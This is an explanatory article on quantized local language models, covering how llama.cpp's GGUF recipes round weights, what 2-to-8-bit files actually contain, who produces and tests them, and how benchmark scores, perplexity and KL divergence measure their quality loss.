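# How good are quantized local language models at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits, and who has checked?

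## Quantized model files, their bit widths and who makes them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies its inputs. Even a model small enough for a home computer has a few billion weights, and developers usually publish each one as a 16-bit number. Quantization rounds the weights to a small set of values so that they can be stored in fewer bits. Most people who run models on their own machines use quantized copies, which save memory and time. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, takes up 14.96 GiB at 16 bits, according to the manual page for *quantize*, the quantizing tool of llama.cpp, the inference engine behind much local use. A common 4-bit copy takes up 4.58 GiB and generated about 72 tokens a second, compared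 with 29 for the original.

Rounding discards information, so the quantized copy may not behave like the original. Users judge a copy by its number of bits, by how much its predictions measurably differ from the original's, or by its results on tasks. Someone other than the model's developer often makes the copy, so it may also be unclear who, if anyone, has tested that particular file.

### Rounding a block of weights

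llama.cpp divides each of a model's weight matrices (its tensors) into short blocks and rounds each block separately. For every weight it stores a small integer, the code. For every block it stores a scale, which is the distance between neighbouring values that the codes can represent. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, a comparison of 13 llama.cpp recipes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gives the general form:

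q = clip(round(w / s) + z, q_min, q_max)

ŵ = s (q − z)

Here w is the original weight, s the scale, q the stored code and ŵ the value the engine restores when it runs the model. The integer z shifts the grid up or down, and "clip" moves any result outside the range of codes to the nearest end. With b bits there are 2^b codes. The simplest formats fix z at zero and store only the scale. Others add an offset m, the block's minimum, and restore each weight as ŵ = s q + m.

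A simplified block might hold four weights, 0.12, −0.30, 0.07 and 0.70, though real blocks are longer, typically 32 weights. If the scale is set so that the largest weight gets the largest code, 0.70 becomes 127 at 8 bits, 7 at 4 bits and 1 at 2 bits.

| Bits | Scale | Codes | Restored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0055 | 22, −54, 13, 127 | 0.121, −0.298, 0.072, 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1, −3, 1, 7 | 0.10, −0.30, 0.10, 0.70 |
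| 2 | 0.70 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.70 |

At 8 bits the errors appear in the third decimal place. At 4 bits 0.12 and 0.07 become the same number, and at 2 bits three of the four weights round to zero. Storing an offset for each block, in addition to the scale, reduces this loss. With codes from 0 to 3, a minimum of −0.30 and a scale of 0.33, the 2-bit version restores the weights to 0.03, −0.30, 0.03 and 0.70. This preserves the negative weight, but the two small ones are still indistinguishable.

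Kurt also gives the standard estimate of how rounding error grows as bits are removed. If the errors are spread evenly over one step of width Δ, their variance is Δ²/12. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step and so quadruples the variance. The estimate assumes a fine grid, so it is least reliable at 2 bits, where the errors in the example are as large as the weights.

Blocks are short because a single large weight reduces the resolution of its whole block, but of no other block. In the example, the 0.70 set the step for its three neighbours. If it had been in another block, the largest remaining weight would have been 0.30, and the 4-bit step would have been about 0.04 instead of 0.10.

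### Why "4-bit" files have almost 5 bits per weight

Shorter blocks make a file larger because each block stores its own scale. In Q4_0, one of llama.cpp's older formats, each block holds 32 four-bit codes and one 16-bit scale. That is 144 bits for 32 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight. Adding a 16-bit offset to each block would raise this to 5 bits per weight.

The newer K-quants reduce this overhead by quantizing the scales too. They divide each super-block of 256 weights into smaller groups. Modular's *block_Q4_K*, a reference page from a company that makes software for running models, lists the contents of one 4-bit super-block: a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit minimum for the whole super-block, 12 bytes of 6-bit scales and minimums for the groups, and 128 bytes of codes. The 12 bytes have room for sixteen 6-bit numbers, enough for a scale and a minimum for each of eight groups of 32 weights.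 The total is 144 bytes for 256 weights, again 4.5 bits each, so Q4_K is the same size as Q4_0 but adds an offset, the minimum, for each group. By the same arithmetic, the tensor sizes in Crucible's *GGML Types*, the documentation of a programming library, give 2.625 bits per weight for Q2_K and 6.5625 for Q6_K.

These figures describe single tensors. A whole file usually mixes several types, because llama.cpp stores some tensors more precisely than others. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) explains that a name such as Q3_K_M stands for a fixed mix of types across the model. The last letter (S, M or L) marks the mix as small, medium or large, and the "pure" option turns mixing off. The developer Qwen recommends mixing in *llama.cpp*, its guide to quantizing its models, saying that a good mix greatly reduces the error for a slight increase in size.

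A file's size determines its average bits per weight. The original model has 16 bits per weight, and Kurt's Q4_K_M file was 69.41% smaller, so it has 16 × (1 − 0.6941), or about 4.9 bits per weight. The table lists these whole-file averages for Llama-3.1-8B next to the bit width of the main tensor type in each recipe. Kurt made no Q2_K file, so the whole-file figure in that row comes from llama.cpp's documentation, as do all the sizes in GiB.

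| Recipe | Bits per weight, main tensor type | Size reduction in Kurt | Bits per weight, whole file | File size in llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 46.87% | 8.50 | 7.95 GiB |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 58.98% | 6.56 | 6.14 GiB |
| Q4_K_M | 4.50 | 69.41% | 4.89 | 4.58 GiB |
| Q2_K | 2.63 | none | 3.16 | 2.95 GiB |

In the text of the same paper, Kurt lists Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits and Q3_K_S at about 3.44. Those are the values for the tensor types Q4_K and Q3_K, and they probably came from descriptions of those types. Kurt's file sizes imply 4.89 and 3.64 bits, which match llama.cpp's documentation, so these figures are more reliable.

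The nominal widths are therefore least accurate at the low end. Q8_0 uses 6% more bits per weight than its nominal width, and Q2_K uses 58% more. A Q4_K_M file is about one and a half times as large as a Q2_K file of the same model, not twice as large. The discrepancy is greater still for very small models. Patodiya examined files of the half-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, whose matrix rows are 896 weights long. K-quant super-blocks hold 256 weights and do not divide evenly into these rows, so the quantizer falls back to 4-bit types for most of the matrices. Files labelled Q2_K and Q3_K had 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight, more than a Q4_K_M file of the 8-billion-weight Llama.

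The mix of bit widths behind a label can also change between versions of llama.cpp. Patodiya found that a public registry's Q2_K file for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, had 2.96 bits per weight, while a Q2_K file made with the current llama.cpp had 3.16 because the program now stores 32 attention tensors at 3 bits.

### What an importance matrix changes

Placing the largest weight on the largest code is convenient, but another scale can give a smaller rounding error. For K-quants, the program searches for the scale that minimizes the block's total rounding error, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026). In the 2-bit example, with the codes −1, 0 and 1, the search would choose a scale of 0.50 instead of 0.70. The restored weights would be 0, −0.50, 0 and 0.50, and the sum of squared errors would fall from 0.109 to 0.099.

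That sum treats all four weights alike, but an error in one weight can distort the output more than the same error in another. A layer multiplies each weight by an activation, the value that arrives from the layer before, so errors matter more in weights that regularly meet large activations. An importance matrix records the size of these activations. A llama.cpp tool produces one by running the model on a sample text, the calibration text, and summing the squared activations. The quantizer then uses these sums to weight the rounding errors when it looks for the best scale.

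If the −0.30 in the example is four times as important as each of its neighbours, the best scale moves from 0.50 to 0.38. The important weight now restores to −0.38, which is 0.08 from its true value instead of 0.20. The 0.70 restores to 0.38, further from its true value than before, but that error counts for less. The block takes up the same number of bits as it did without the matrix.

For this reason, two files with the same name and size can differ in quality. llama.cpp's documentation highly recommends using an importance matrix, and Qwen advises a calibration text that resembles the intended use, but the uploader chooses that text for the user. The matrix matters most at low widths, where the grid is coarsest, and Patodiya found 2-bit and 3-bit files of small models that did not work at all without one. The recipe name doesn't show whether the uploader used a matrix, but the file's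 internal metadata can. Patodiya took the absence of the usual metadata entries as a sign that certain registry files were uncalibrated, and confirmed this for five of them by rebuilding them.

Two calibrated methods are common outside GGUF, the llama.cpp file format, mostly at 4 bits. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. It calculates the adjustments from activations on a calibration text.

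AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) rescales the weights that meet large activations before rounding, so that they lose less precision. Qwen's guide therefore describes it as a way to make weights easier to quantize, and shows how to apply it before making a GGUF file.

Programs for GPTQ and AWQ are mainly designed for graphics cards. The tutorial *llama.cpp GGUF quantization*, on the blog The Kaitchup, warns that they are not optimized for ordinary processors. People who run models on laptops therefore come across GGUF files more often, but much of the academic literature is about GPTQ and AWQ.

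### From the developer to the user

The developer trains a model, evaluates it (normally at 16 bits) and publishes the weights. An uploader converts them to GGUF, which Hugging Face's *GGUF* defines as a single file that contains both the tensors and the model's metadata. The metadata include the rules for cutting text into tokens and usually a chat template, which separates the user's messages from the model's. The uploader may then compute an importance matrix. Next, the uploader runs the quantizer once for each recipe and publishes the resulting files in a registry such as Hugging Face or the Ollama library. The user's runtime, which may be llama.cpp or a program built on it such as Ollama, downloads and runs one of the files.

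Some developers, such as Qwen, quantize their models and publish the GGUF files themselves. More often, as Liu and Tsai note, a third party does the quantizing. In August 2026 they examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that the 198 with usable files came from 61 publishers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which analysed Hugging Face's complete download records, describes a new layer of intermediaries between developers and users. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the account lmstudio-community, which republishes other developers' models in formats for local use, had 16.4% of all downloads, and DeepSeek was next with 9.6%. These shares cover image, speech and video models as well as language models, so they show how widely intermediaries are used but don't measure the market for quantized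 text models.

Each step can introduce faults unrelated to rounding. Patodiya reports that in 2024 the maintainers of llama.cpp discovered that many older GGUF files lacked a setting for splitting text into tokens. Without it, the runtime used a default rule that was almost always wrong. Two years later, 26 of the 305 Ollama files in Patodiya's study still lacked the setting, though some of them worked. Two files from another uploader performed badly because they had no chat template, and their performance recovered once Patodiya supplied the right one. An uploader can also start from an already quantized file, which can severely reduce quality, according to a warning in llama.cpp.

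A quantized file could be tested before upload, on arrival at the registry, or after download. The uploader has the 16-bit original and can compare the two directly. Qwen's guide includes a measurement of perplexity (how badly a model predicts a given text) for this purpose, and Qwen says it withholds mixes that do not work. A registry could run a short test on each file. Patodiya designed a screen of 15 programming tasks that takes about 30 seconds of generation per file on one consumer graphics card, but found no record of any functional test on the registry pages or in the metadata. Users can test the file with the runtime and template they will use, but many chose a quantized file because their machines cannot hold the original, so they cannot compare the two.

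### Tests of distributed files and tests of new conversions

Published experiments differ in whose files they test. Patodiya downloaded and ran the 305 Ollama files and 22 popular files from Hugging Face. Kurt quantized the 16-bit Llama 13 times with llama.cpp's own tool and tested the results. Kurt's design isolates the effect of the recipe, since everything else stays the same. It doesn't show that an uploader's Q4_K_M file performs as well, because the uploader may have used another mix, another version of the software or an importance matrix, which the command in Kurt's paper does not include. Patodiya's study is an independent evaluation in the strict sense, which requires that the tester neither made the quantized files nor gains from their ranking. Kurt's study is not, because Kurt made the files.

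The more a researcher knows about an uploader's recipe, the better a new conversion can stand in for the distributed file. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the model cards (the description pages that accompany the files), they reproduced none of the Q4_K_M files bit for bit. When they also used the compiler's floating-point setting and, for some models, the exact type of each tensor, seven of eight files matched on ordinary PC processors. A mismatch in bits doesn't necessarily mean a difference in quality, since the compiler setting that made the output uniform across machines changed perplexity by only 0.06%. A different mix of tensor types or a different calibration text can matter more.

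Patodiya had more success with five faulty Ollama files, rebuilding them from the developers' weights without calibration. All five rebuilt files matched the distributed ones in every tensor, though one did so only after Patodiya restored the older mix. When the files match like this, results for the rebuilt file also apply to the distributed one, at least under the same runtime and template.

Files with different names can also contain the same weights. The Phi-3.5-mini file in the Ollama library matches three uploads on Hugging Face: two are byte-for-byte identical to it, and the third has identical tensors. *MemVanta* (2026), a paper on running GGUF models on ordinary processors, therefore recommends that researchers record the exact file name, size, cryptographic hash, quantization, tokenizer metadata and source of whatever they test.

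## The case for choosing a file by its bit width

A model's registry page may list a dozen or more quantized files, often with little more than a recipe name, a size and a short label to tell them apart. The common rule for choosing among them is that 8 and 6 bits are nearly lossless, 4 bits is a good default and 2 bits is a last resort.

Developers and uploaders both recommend files by bit width. Mistral's GGUF guide describes Q8_0 as very close to lossless and recommends Q6_K, Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M. On the model card *granite 4.2 8b GGUF*, the uploader of an IBM model tells undecided users to take Q4_K_M and calls Q8_0 "generally unneeded". *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* labels Q6_K "near perfect" and Q4_K_M the default size for most uses. Qwen says it usually quantizes its own models to 4, 5, 6 and 8 bits. The blog post *GGUF quantization guide* marks Q2_K as not recommended.

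### Why the loss accelerates as bits are removed

The theoretical argument builds on the estimate that each bit removed roughly quadruples the variance of the rounding error. Suppose that the largest weight in a block has magnitude a, and that the quantizer spaces its codes evenly between −a and a. With b bits, according to Kurt, the step is

Δ ≈ 2a / (2^b − 1)

The typical error in a single weight is the square root of the variance, Δ/√12. The table shows this error as a share of the block's largest weight.

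| Bits | Steps between −a and a | Typical error | Error variance (8 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 0.23% | 1 |
| 6 | 63 | 0.92% | 16 |
| 4 | 15 | 3.8% | 289 |
| 3 | 7 | 8.2% | 1,327 |
| 2 | 3 | 19% | 7,225 |

Each bit removed per weight saves the same amount of memory, which is 1 GB for a model with 8 billion weights. Going from 8 bits to 6 therefore saves as much as going from 4 to 2, but the first change adds less than one percentage point to the typical error and the second adds about 15.

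A model can tolerate some of this error because each layer adds up many products. Errors that are as often positive as negative partly cancel in the sum, so a 4% error in individual weights doesn't necessarily produce a 4% error in the output. The theory can't predict how much error is too much, so that has to be tested on actual models.

### Kurt's comparison of 13 recipes

Kurt's study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the most direct test of the rule for GGUF files. Kurt ran five benchmarks on the original model and on files made with 13 recipes, ranging from 3 to 8 bits. GSM8K consists of school-level math word problems, and the prompt included five worked examples. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. IFEval tests whether the model follows explicit instructions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether the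 model prefers true answers to common falsehoods. Kurt averaged the five scores with equal weight and measured perplexity separately on WikiText-2, a standard text collection. The bits per weight in the table are whole-file averages from llama.cpp's documentation.

| Recipe | Bits per weight | GSM8K | HellaSwag | IFEval | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
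| F16 (original) | 16.00 | 77.63 | 72.51 | 78.93 | 63.50 | 54.79 | 69.47 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 77.48 | 72.52 | 78.79 | 63.43 | 54.81 | 69.41 | 7.33 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 78.17 | 72.48 | 77.63 | 63.17 | 54.71 | 69.23 | 7.35 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 77.41 | 72.35 | 79.06 | 62.43 | 54.49 | 69.15 | 7.56 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 68.31 | 71.87 | 73.89 | 59.31 | 54.08 | 65.49 | 8.96 |

The average score falls by only 0.32 points down to Q4_K_M, which is within the statistical noise of such scores. Q4_K_M is 3.37 GiB smaller than Q8_0 and scores 0.26 points less. Q3_K_S, the next step down in the table, saves another 1.17 GiB but loses 3.66 points. Per GiB saved, the second reduction loses about 40 times as many points as the first.

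At 3 bits, the GSM8K score drops the most, by 9.32 points, from 77.63 to 68.31. IFEval drops by about 5 points and MMLU by about 4, while HellaSwag and TruthfulQA each drop by less than one. A likely reason is that a GSM8K answer takes several steps of written reasoning, any of which can go wrong, whereas HellaSwag only requires the model to rank endings it is given.

Kurt's perplexities also allow a rough check of the theory. The recipes Q6_K, Q5_K_S, Q4_K_S and Q3_K_S are about one bit per weight apart, and they raise the original model's perplexity by 0.03, 0.11, 0.30 and 1.64. If the harm is proportional to the error variance, each increase should be about four times the one before. The actual factors are 3.7, 2.7 and 5.5, with a geometric mean of 3.8. Kurt rounded perplexity to two decimals, so the mean could be anywhere from about 3.4 to 4.3, which is still close to the prediction.

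The older Llama 3 8B gives a similar result. Its perplexity rises by 0.0011 at Q8_0, 0.0202 at Q6_K and 0.1499 at Q4_K_M, according to llama.cpp figures reproduced in *Comparing Quantized Performance in Llama Models*, an informal post. The increase grows by a factor of 18 from Q8_0 to Q6_K and 7 from Q6_K to Q4_K_M, compared with the factors of about 15 and 10 predicted from the differences in bits per weight. The perplexities should not be compared with figures from other software because, according to llama.cpp, they depend strongly on implementation details.

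Kurt's other 3-bit files, Q3_K_M and Q3_K_L, lost much less than Q3_K_S, averaging 68.07 and 68.78. Kurt concludes that the details of a format matter at least as much as the "3-bit" label. But these files are also larger, at 4.00 and 4.30 bits per weight, so much of the improvement may come from the extra bits. For someone choosing a file by bit width, the average across the whole file is a better guide than the number in the format's name.

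Kurt considers Q5_0, an older 5-bit recipe, a better choice than Q6_K and Q8_0 because it is smaller and had the highest average score, 69.92, slightly above the original model's. When memory is tighter, Kurt recommends Q4_K_S (69.17) as the default. That ranking depends on differences of less than one point. Kurt warns that Q5_0's apparent gain over the original may be noise, and so may the order of the other files near the top. The scores are better evidence that the files from Q4_K_S upward are nearly equal than that any one of them is best.

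Speed is a weaker reason for choosing fewer bits. On Kurt's server, which ran the models on ordinary processors, every quantized file generated text faster than the original's 2.83 tokens a second, and Q3_K_S was fastest at 9.91. But files with fewer bits weren't always faster. Q6_K reached 6.33 tokens a second, compared with 5.12 for Q4_K_M and 5.03 for Q8_0.

One result in Kurt's appendix fits the rule poorly. The GSM8K scores above come from a lenient method that extracts the final number from the model's answer, whatever its format. A stricter method also requires the expected format, and under it the original scored 24.64, Q4_K_M 14.48, Q3_K_S 22.14 and Q5_0 37.68. The original's low score shows that the strict method mostly measures formatting rather than arithmetic. The 4-bit file still lost about 10 points, compared with 2.5 for the smallest 3-bit file, which could affect a program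 that reads answers in a fixed format.

The study has no 2-bit file, so it can't show how bad the rule's last resort is. It covers one model of one size and doesn't test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Kurt made the files without an importance matrix, so the results may be pessimistic, especially at 3 bits. The 13 files are on Hugging Face for others to test, but they are not the ones most users download. Kurt advises users to check their final choice on their own tasks.

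### Evidence from larger models

*"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. It was presented at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and reports more than 500,000 evaluations of three formats. FP8 uses 8-bit floating-point numbers for both weights and activations, and INT8 uses 8-bit integers for both. INT4 uses 4 bits for the weights and leaves the activations at 16. None of these is a GGUF format. The researchers ran the models in vLLM, an inference engine designed mainly for servers, and used GPTQ for the integer weights.

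They measured recovery, the quantized model's score as a percentage of the original's. The table shows recovery on two sets of benchmarks, versions 1 and 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Version 2 is harder and subtracts the score that guessing would produce.

| Format | v1, 8B | v1, 70B | v1, 405B | v2, 8B | v2, 70B | v2, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 99.31% | 99.72% | 100.12% | 101.2% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
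| INT8 | 100.31% | 99.87% | 99.32% | 101.5% | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| INT4 | 98.72% | 99.53% | 99.98% | 96.1% | 97.4% | 98.9% |

On version 1, recovery averaged 99.75% for the 8-bit formats and 99.36% for INT4. The lowest recovery in the table was 96.1%, on version 2, where INT4 lowered the smallest model's average score from 27.6 to 26.5. Recovery above 100% doesn't show that quantization improves a model, since small differences go in both directions.

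Results on open-ended tasks were similar. On coding tests, the 8-bit models recovered 99.9% of the original models' scores and the 4-bit models 98.9%. On Arena-Hard, in which another language model judges replies to 500 difficult prompts, the confidence intervals of the quantized models and the originals overlapped. All formats recovered about 98% or more on RULER, which tests how well models use long texts, though the researchers lacked the resources to run it on the 405-billion-weight model.

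Kurtić and colleagues also tested six reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. DeepSeek had trained these smaller models on the output of its R1 model. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, INT4 recovered 97.2% to 99.5% of the original score for the models with 7 billion or more weights. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, INT4 recovered 93.5% and FP8 recovered 100.3%. At 4 bits, the evidence is strongest for models with at least several billion weights.

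All five authors work at Red Hat, a software company that markets AI products and publishes quantized models. In Red Hat's October 2024 account of the experiments, four of them say they tested "our latest quantized models" and refer readers to the company's collection on Hugging Face. The same people therefore made and tested the files, and their employer benefits from good results, so the evaluation is not independent.

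Red Hat's account also says that its team chose the settings for each model to optimize results on version 1 of the leaderboard. The version 1 scores therefore partly reflect that tuning, and version 2, which the team kept for checking, is the fairer test. The same account reports recovery above 99% on version 1 for every format and size, but the later paper gives 98.72% for the smallest model at INT4. This small difference is easy to find in the paper's detailed tables, and outsiders can repeat the tests because the models are public.

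Red Hat's evidence shows what careful quantization can achieve at 8 and 4 bits. It applies to a Q4_K_M file only if bit width matters more than format and method, because Q4_K_M files have little else in common with Red Hat's 4-bit files. Q4_K_M uses more bits per weight on average and divides the weights into smaller groups, which should help, but the uploader may not have calibrated the file.

### Why 4 bits became the default

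A user with limited memory often has to choose between a large model at low precision and a small one at high precision. For example, a model with 60 billion weights at 4 bits takes up as much memory as one with 30 billion at 8 bits, about 30 GB not counting the quantization scales. In *The case for 4-bit precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) studied which of two such models would be more accurate. Their paper predates most of today's GGUF recipes.

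They ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with between 19 million and 176 billion weights, from families such as OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-2. They measured accuracy as the average score on four tests of language understanding and common sense. For a given total number of bits, accuracy rose as they reduced the precision from 16 bits to 4 and used the saved memory for a larger model. Going further, to 3 bits, lowered accuracy for every model except the largest BLOOM, where 3 bits did slightly but not significantly better.

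The same experiments supported the rule at higher widths. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found no significant loss at 6 to 8 bits compared with 16 bits. No refinement of the method improved the trade-off at those widths, apparently because too little error was left to remove. At 3 bits, the largest OPT and Pythia models performed close to chance.

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer's results give a reason to choose a 4-bit file even if it is measurably worse than an 8-bit file of the same model. If only a smaller model would fit at 8 bits, the larger model at 4 bits can be the better choice. Whether 4 bits is still the threshold is less certain, because the models date from 2022 or earlier and Dettmers and Zettlemoyer expected that methods using calibration data might make lower widths worthwhile.

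llama.cpp's early measurements followed the same order. In September 2023, llama.cpp's *perplexity* (2023) listed increases for Llama 2 70B, a larger and older Meta model, of 1.26% at Q5_0, 3.61% at Q4_0 and 8.82% at Q2_K.

### What the rule assumes

Anyone who chooses a file by its bit width assumes that the loss of quality depends mainly on the number of bits, and only slightly on the quantization method, the model and the task. The studies that support this rule also contain evidence against that assumption.

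Kurtić and colleagues compared two 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on the 8-billion-weight Llama. The two were nearly equal on academic benchmarks, but on chat and coding tasks GPTQ averaged 52.3 and AWQ 49.4, compared with 53.7 for the original model. The settings can matter more than the choice of method. Kurtić and colleagues note that an earlier study found the 405-billion-weight model about 10 points worse at INT8 than at FP8 on version 2 of the leaderboard, although both formats use 8 bits. They reduced the gap to 0.7 points with better tuning.

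The layout of the codes also matters. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found that reducing the block length from 1,024 weights to 64 improved 4-bit Pythia models almost as much as adding a whole bit, though the additional scales used only about a quarter of a bit per weight. In Kurt's data, the older Q4_1 recipe produced a larger file than Q4_K_M but had a higher perplexity, 7.72 compared with 7.56.

4-bit rounding hurts some tasks more than Kurt's averages suggest. *Comparing Quantized Performance in Llama Models* reports what it calls quick tests of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 solving algebra problems step by step. The original solved 37.2%. Two 8-bit versions solved 37.9% and 36.3%, while three 4-bit versions, made with methods other than llama.cpp's, solved 33.7%, 31.3% and 29.3%. The best and worst 4-bit versions were 4.4 points apart, more than the 3.5 points between the best one and the original.

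None of this reverses the general order, and in most of these comparisons a carefully made 4-bit file stayed close to the original. But the rule was established mainly with files whose makers knew the quantization method and often tuned it. Someone who applies it to a downloaded file assumes that the uploader took similar care and that the model tolerates rounding as well as the Llama models did.

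## The case for measuring how far a file departs from the original

Someone who has both a quantized file and its original can check the uploader's work by running both models on the same text and comparing the probabilities each gives to every possible next token. The closer the two sets of probabilities are, the less quantization has changed the model.

This method needs no answer key because the original model's predictions serve as the reference. Any text works, including text in the user's own language or field. The method also takes little compute, because the models only read the text and never write an answer. Even a modest text provides many predictions to compare, about 144,000 for Llama 3 8B on llama.cpp's usual test text. That count is derived from the published margins of error. Kurt's benchmark scores could not distinguish among the files from Q4_K_S upward, but comparing individual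 predictions can clearly distinguish such recipes.

### Perplexity, KL divergence and top-token agreement

For a text of N tokens, a model's perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where xᵢ is the token that actually comes next and p is the probability the model gave it. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1/6 would have a perplexity of 6. Testers run the original and the quantized file separately and compare the two results.

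Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models directly. If P(v) is the original's probability for token v at some position and Q(v) is the quantized file's, the divergence at that position is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

summed over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Testers usually report the mean over all positions.

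Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which both models give the highest probability to the same token.

Suppose that only three tokens could follow "The train leaves at".

| Token | Original | Quantized file | Contribution to the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 × log(0.80/0.70) = 0.107 |
| six | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 × log(0.15/0.20) = −0.043 |
| dawn | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 × log(0.05/0.10) = −0.035 |

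The divergence is about 0.029 nats. "Noon" is still the most probable token in both models, so a program that always picks the most probable token would write "noon" with either one. But chat programs usually sample at random, and they would write "dawn" twice as often.

Swapping P and Q changes the result, from 0.029 to 0.033 in the example. llama.cpp puts the original first, so errors count most on tokens to which the original gave high probability. *A KL Lens on Quantization* (2026) compared both orders for finding the layers most sensitive to rounding in models that combine transformer and state-space layers. The ranking of layers agreed well with a ranking by perplexity when the quantized model came first, but the correlation was weakly negative, about −0.14, when the original came first. In llama.cpp's results for whole files, though, divergence and perplexity put the files in nearly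 the same order.

### Why perplexity can stay flat

Perplexity depends only on the probability a model gives to the token that actually came next, so gains at some positions can cancel losses at others. Suppose the original gives the actual token 0.80 at one position and 0.70 at another, and the quantized file gives it 0.70 and 0.80. Both models have a perplexity of 1/√(0.80 × 0.70), or about 1.34, although the predictions changed at both positions. The divergence is never negative at any position, so it cannot cancel between positions.

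*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found this pattern in real models. On a standard text, the quantized models' log-probabilities looked like the original's with symmetric noise added. Such noise doesn't change the average log-probability, so perplexity stays the same, but the quality of generated text declines as the noise grows. The paper therefore recommends reporting KL divergence as well as perplexity. In practice the errors seldom cancel completely, because a model's probabilities must sum to one. Random errors in its raw scores therefore lower the actual token's log-probability on average, and large errors lower it a lot.

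The logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities is the average of log(P/Q) over the tokens that actually occurred. KL divergence averages the same quantity over all possible tokens, weighted by the original model's probabilities. The two should be about equal if the text follows those probabilities. In llama.cpp's tests of Llama 3 8B, the logarithm of the ratio was 0.028 and the divergence 0.031 at Q4_K_M, and they were 0.448 and 0.445 at Q2_K.

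They gave different results in a test on huy-rocks.vercel.app (2026), a personal blog. The test used WikiText and covered 33 quantized files of Qwen3.6 27B from four uploaders. The table shows five files from one uploader, Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models.

| File | Perplexity | Mean KL divergence | Top-token agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 6.568 | 0.020 | 97.8% |
| Q6_K | 6.567 | 0.028 | 97.1% |
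| Q4_K_M | 6.673 | 0.070 | 94.2% |
| Q3_K_M | 6.454 | 0.129 | 90.4% |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 7.316 | 0.229 | 86.0% |

Q3_K_M had the best perplexity of all 33 files, and the next two were also 3-bit files. But its top token differed from the original's at almost one position in ten, and its divergence from the original was more than six times that of Q8_0.

One possible explanation is that Qwen3.6 is a chat model, whereas the llama.cpp tests used a base model, with no training for conversation. According to llama.cpp's documentation, such training typically raises perplexity even though people rate the output more highly. If rounding weakens the effects of this training, it could make a model slightly better at predicting encyclopedia articles but worse at conversation.

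Perplexity is still somewhat useful as a warning. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) examined models whose activations were rounded to 4 bits, and found that perplexity usually ranked the settings correctly but understated how much factual knowledge the models lost.

### Running the comparison in llama.cpp

llama.cpp's *perplexity* program makes the comparison in two runs. In the first, the tester runs the original on a text, by convention the test portion of WikiText-2, and names an output file with the option `--kl-divergence-base`. According to llama.cpp's source code, the program cuts the text into windows of 512 tokens unless told otherwise and processes each one separately. It scores only the second half of each window, so that the model always has some context. For every scored position it saves the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary,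 compressed to 16 bits each.

The saved file takes up 11 GiB for Llama 2 and 37 GiB for Llama 3, which has a larger vocabulary. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) calculates that a newer model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens needs about 485 KB per position, or roughly 500 GB for a million tokens. Keeping only the 60 most probable tokens reduces this to 480 bytes per position.

In the second run, the tester replaces the original with the quantized file, names the same saved file and adds `--kl-divergence`. The program computes the quantized file's probabilities and prints how they compare with the saved ones. The two models never have to be in memory together, and a user whose machine cannot hold the original can start from someone else's saved file. Johannes Gaessler, whose importance matrices llama.cpp used in its tests, has published several. He withdrew the one for the 70-billion-weight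 Llama 3 Instruct because unstable hardware might have corrupted it. An error in a saved file would affect every comparison that used it.

The output begins with perplexity and mean divergence, each with a margin of error. It then lists the median, upper percentiles and maximum of the divergence, and percentiles for the change in the actual next token's probability. The last line, "Same top p", is the top-token agreement. llama.cpp's documentation gives these results for Llama 3 8B without an importance matrix. In the worst 1% of positions, the actual token's probability fell by at least the number of percentage points shown in the last column.

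| Recipe | Perplexity | Mean KL divergence | Top-token agreement | Fall at the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 6.234 | 0.0014 | 97.7% | 3.7 |
| Q6_K | 6.253 | 0.0055 | 96.0% | 6.8 |
| Q4_K_M | 6.407 | 0.0313 | 91.9% | 19.6 |
| Q2_K | 9.752 | 0.4451 | 71.1% | 87.2 |

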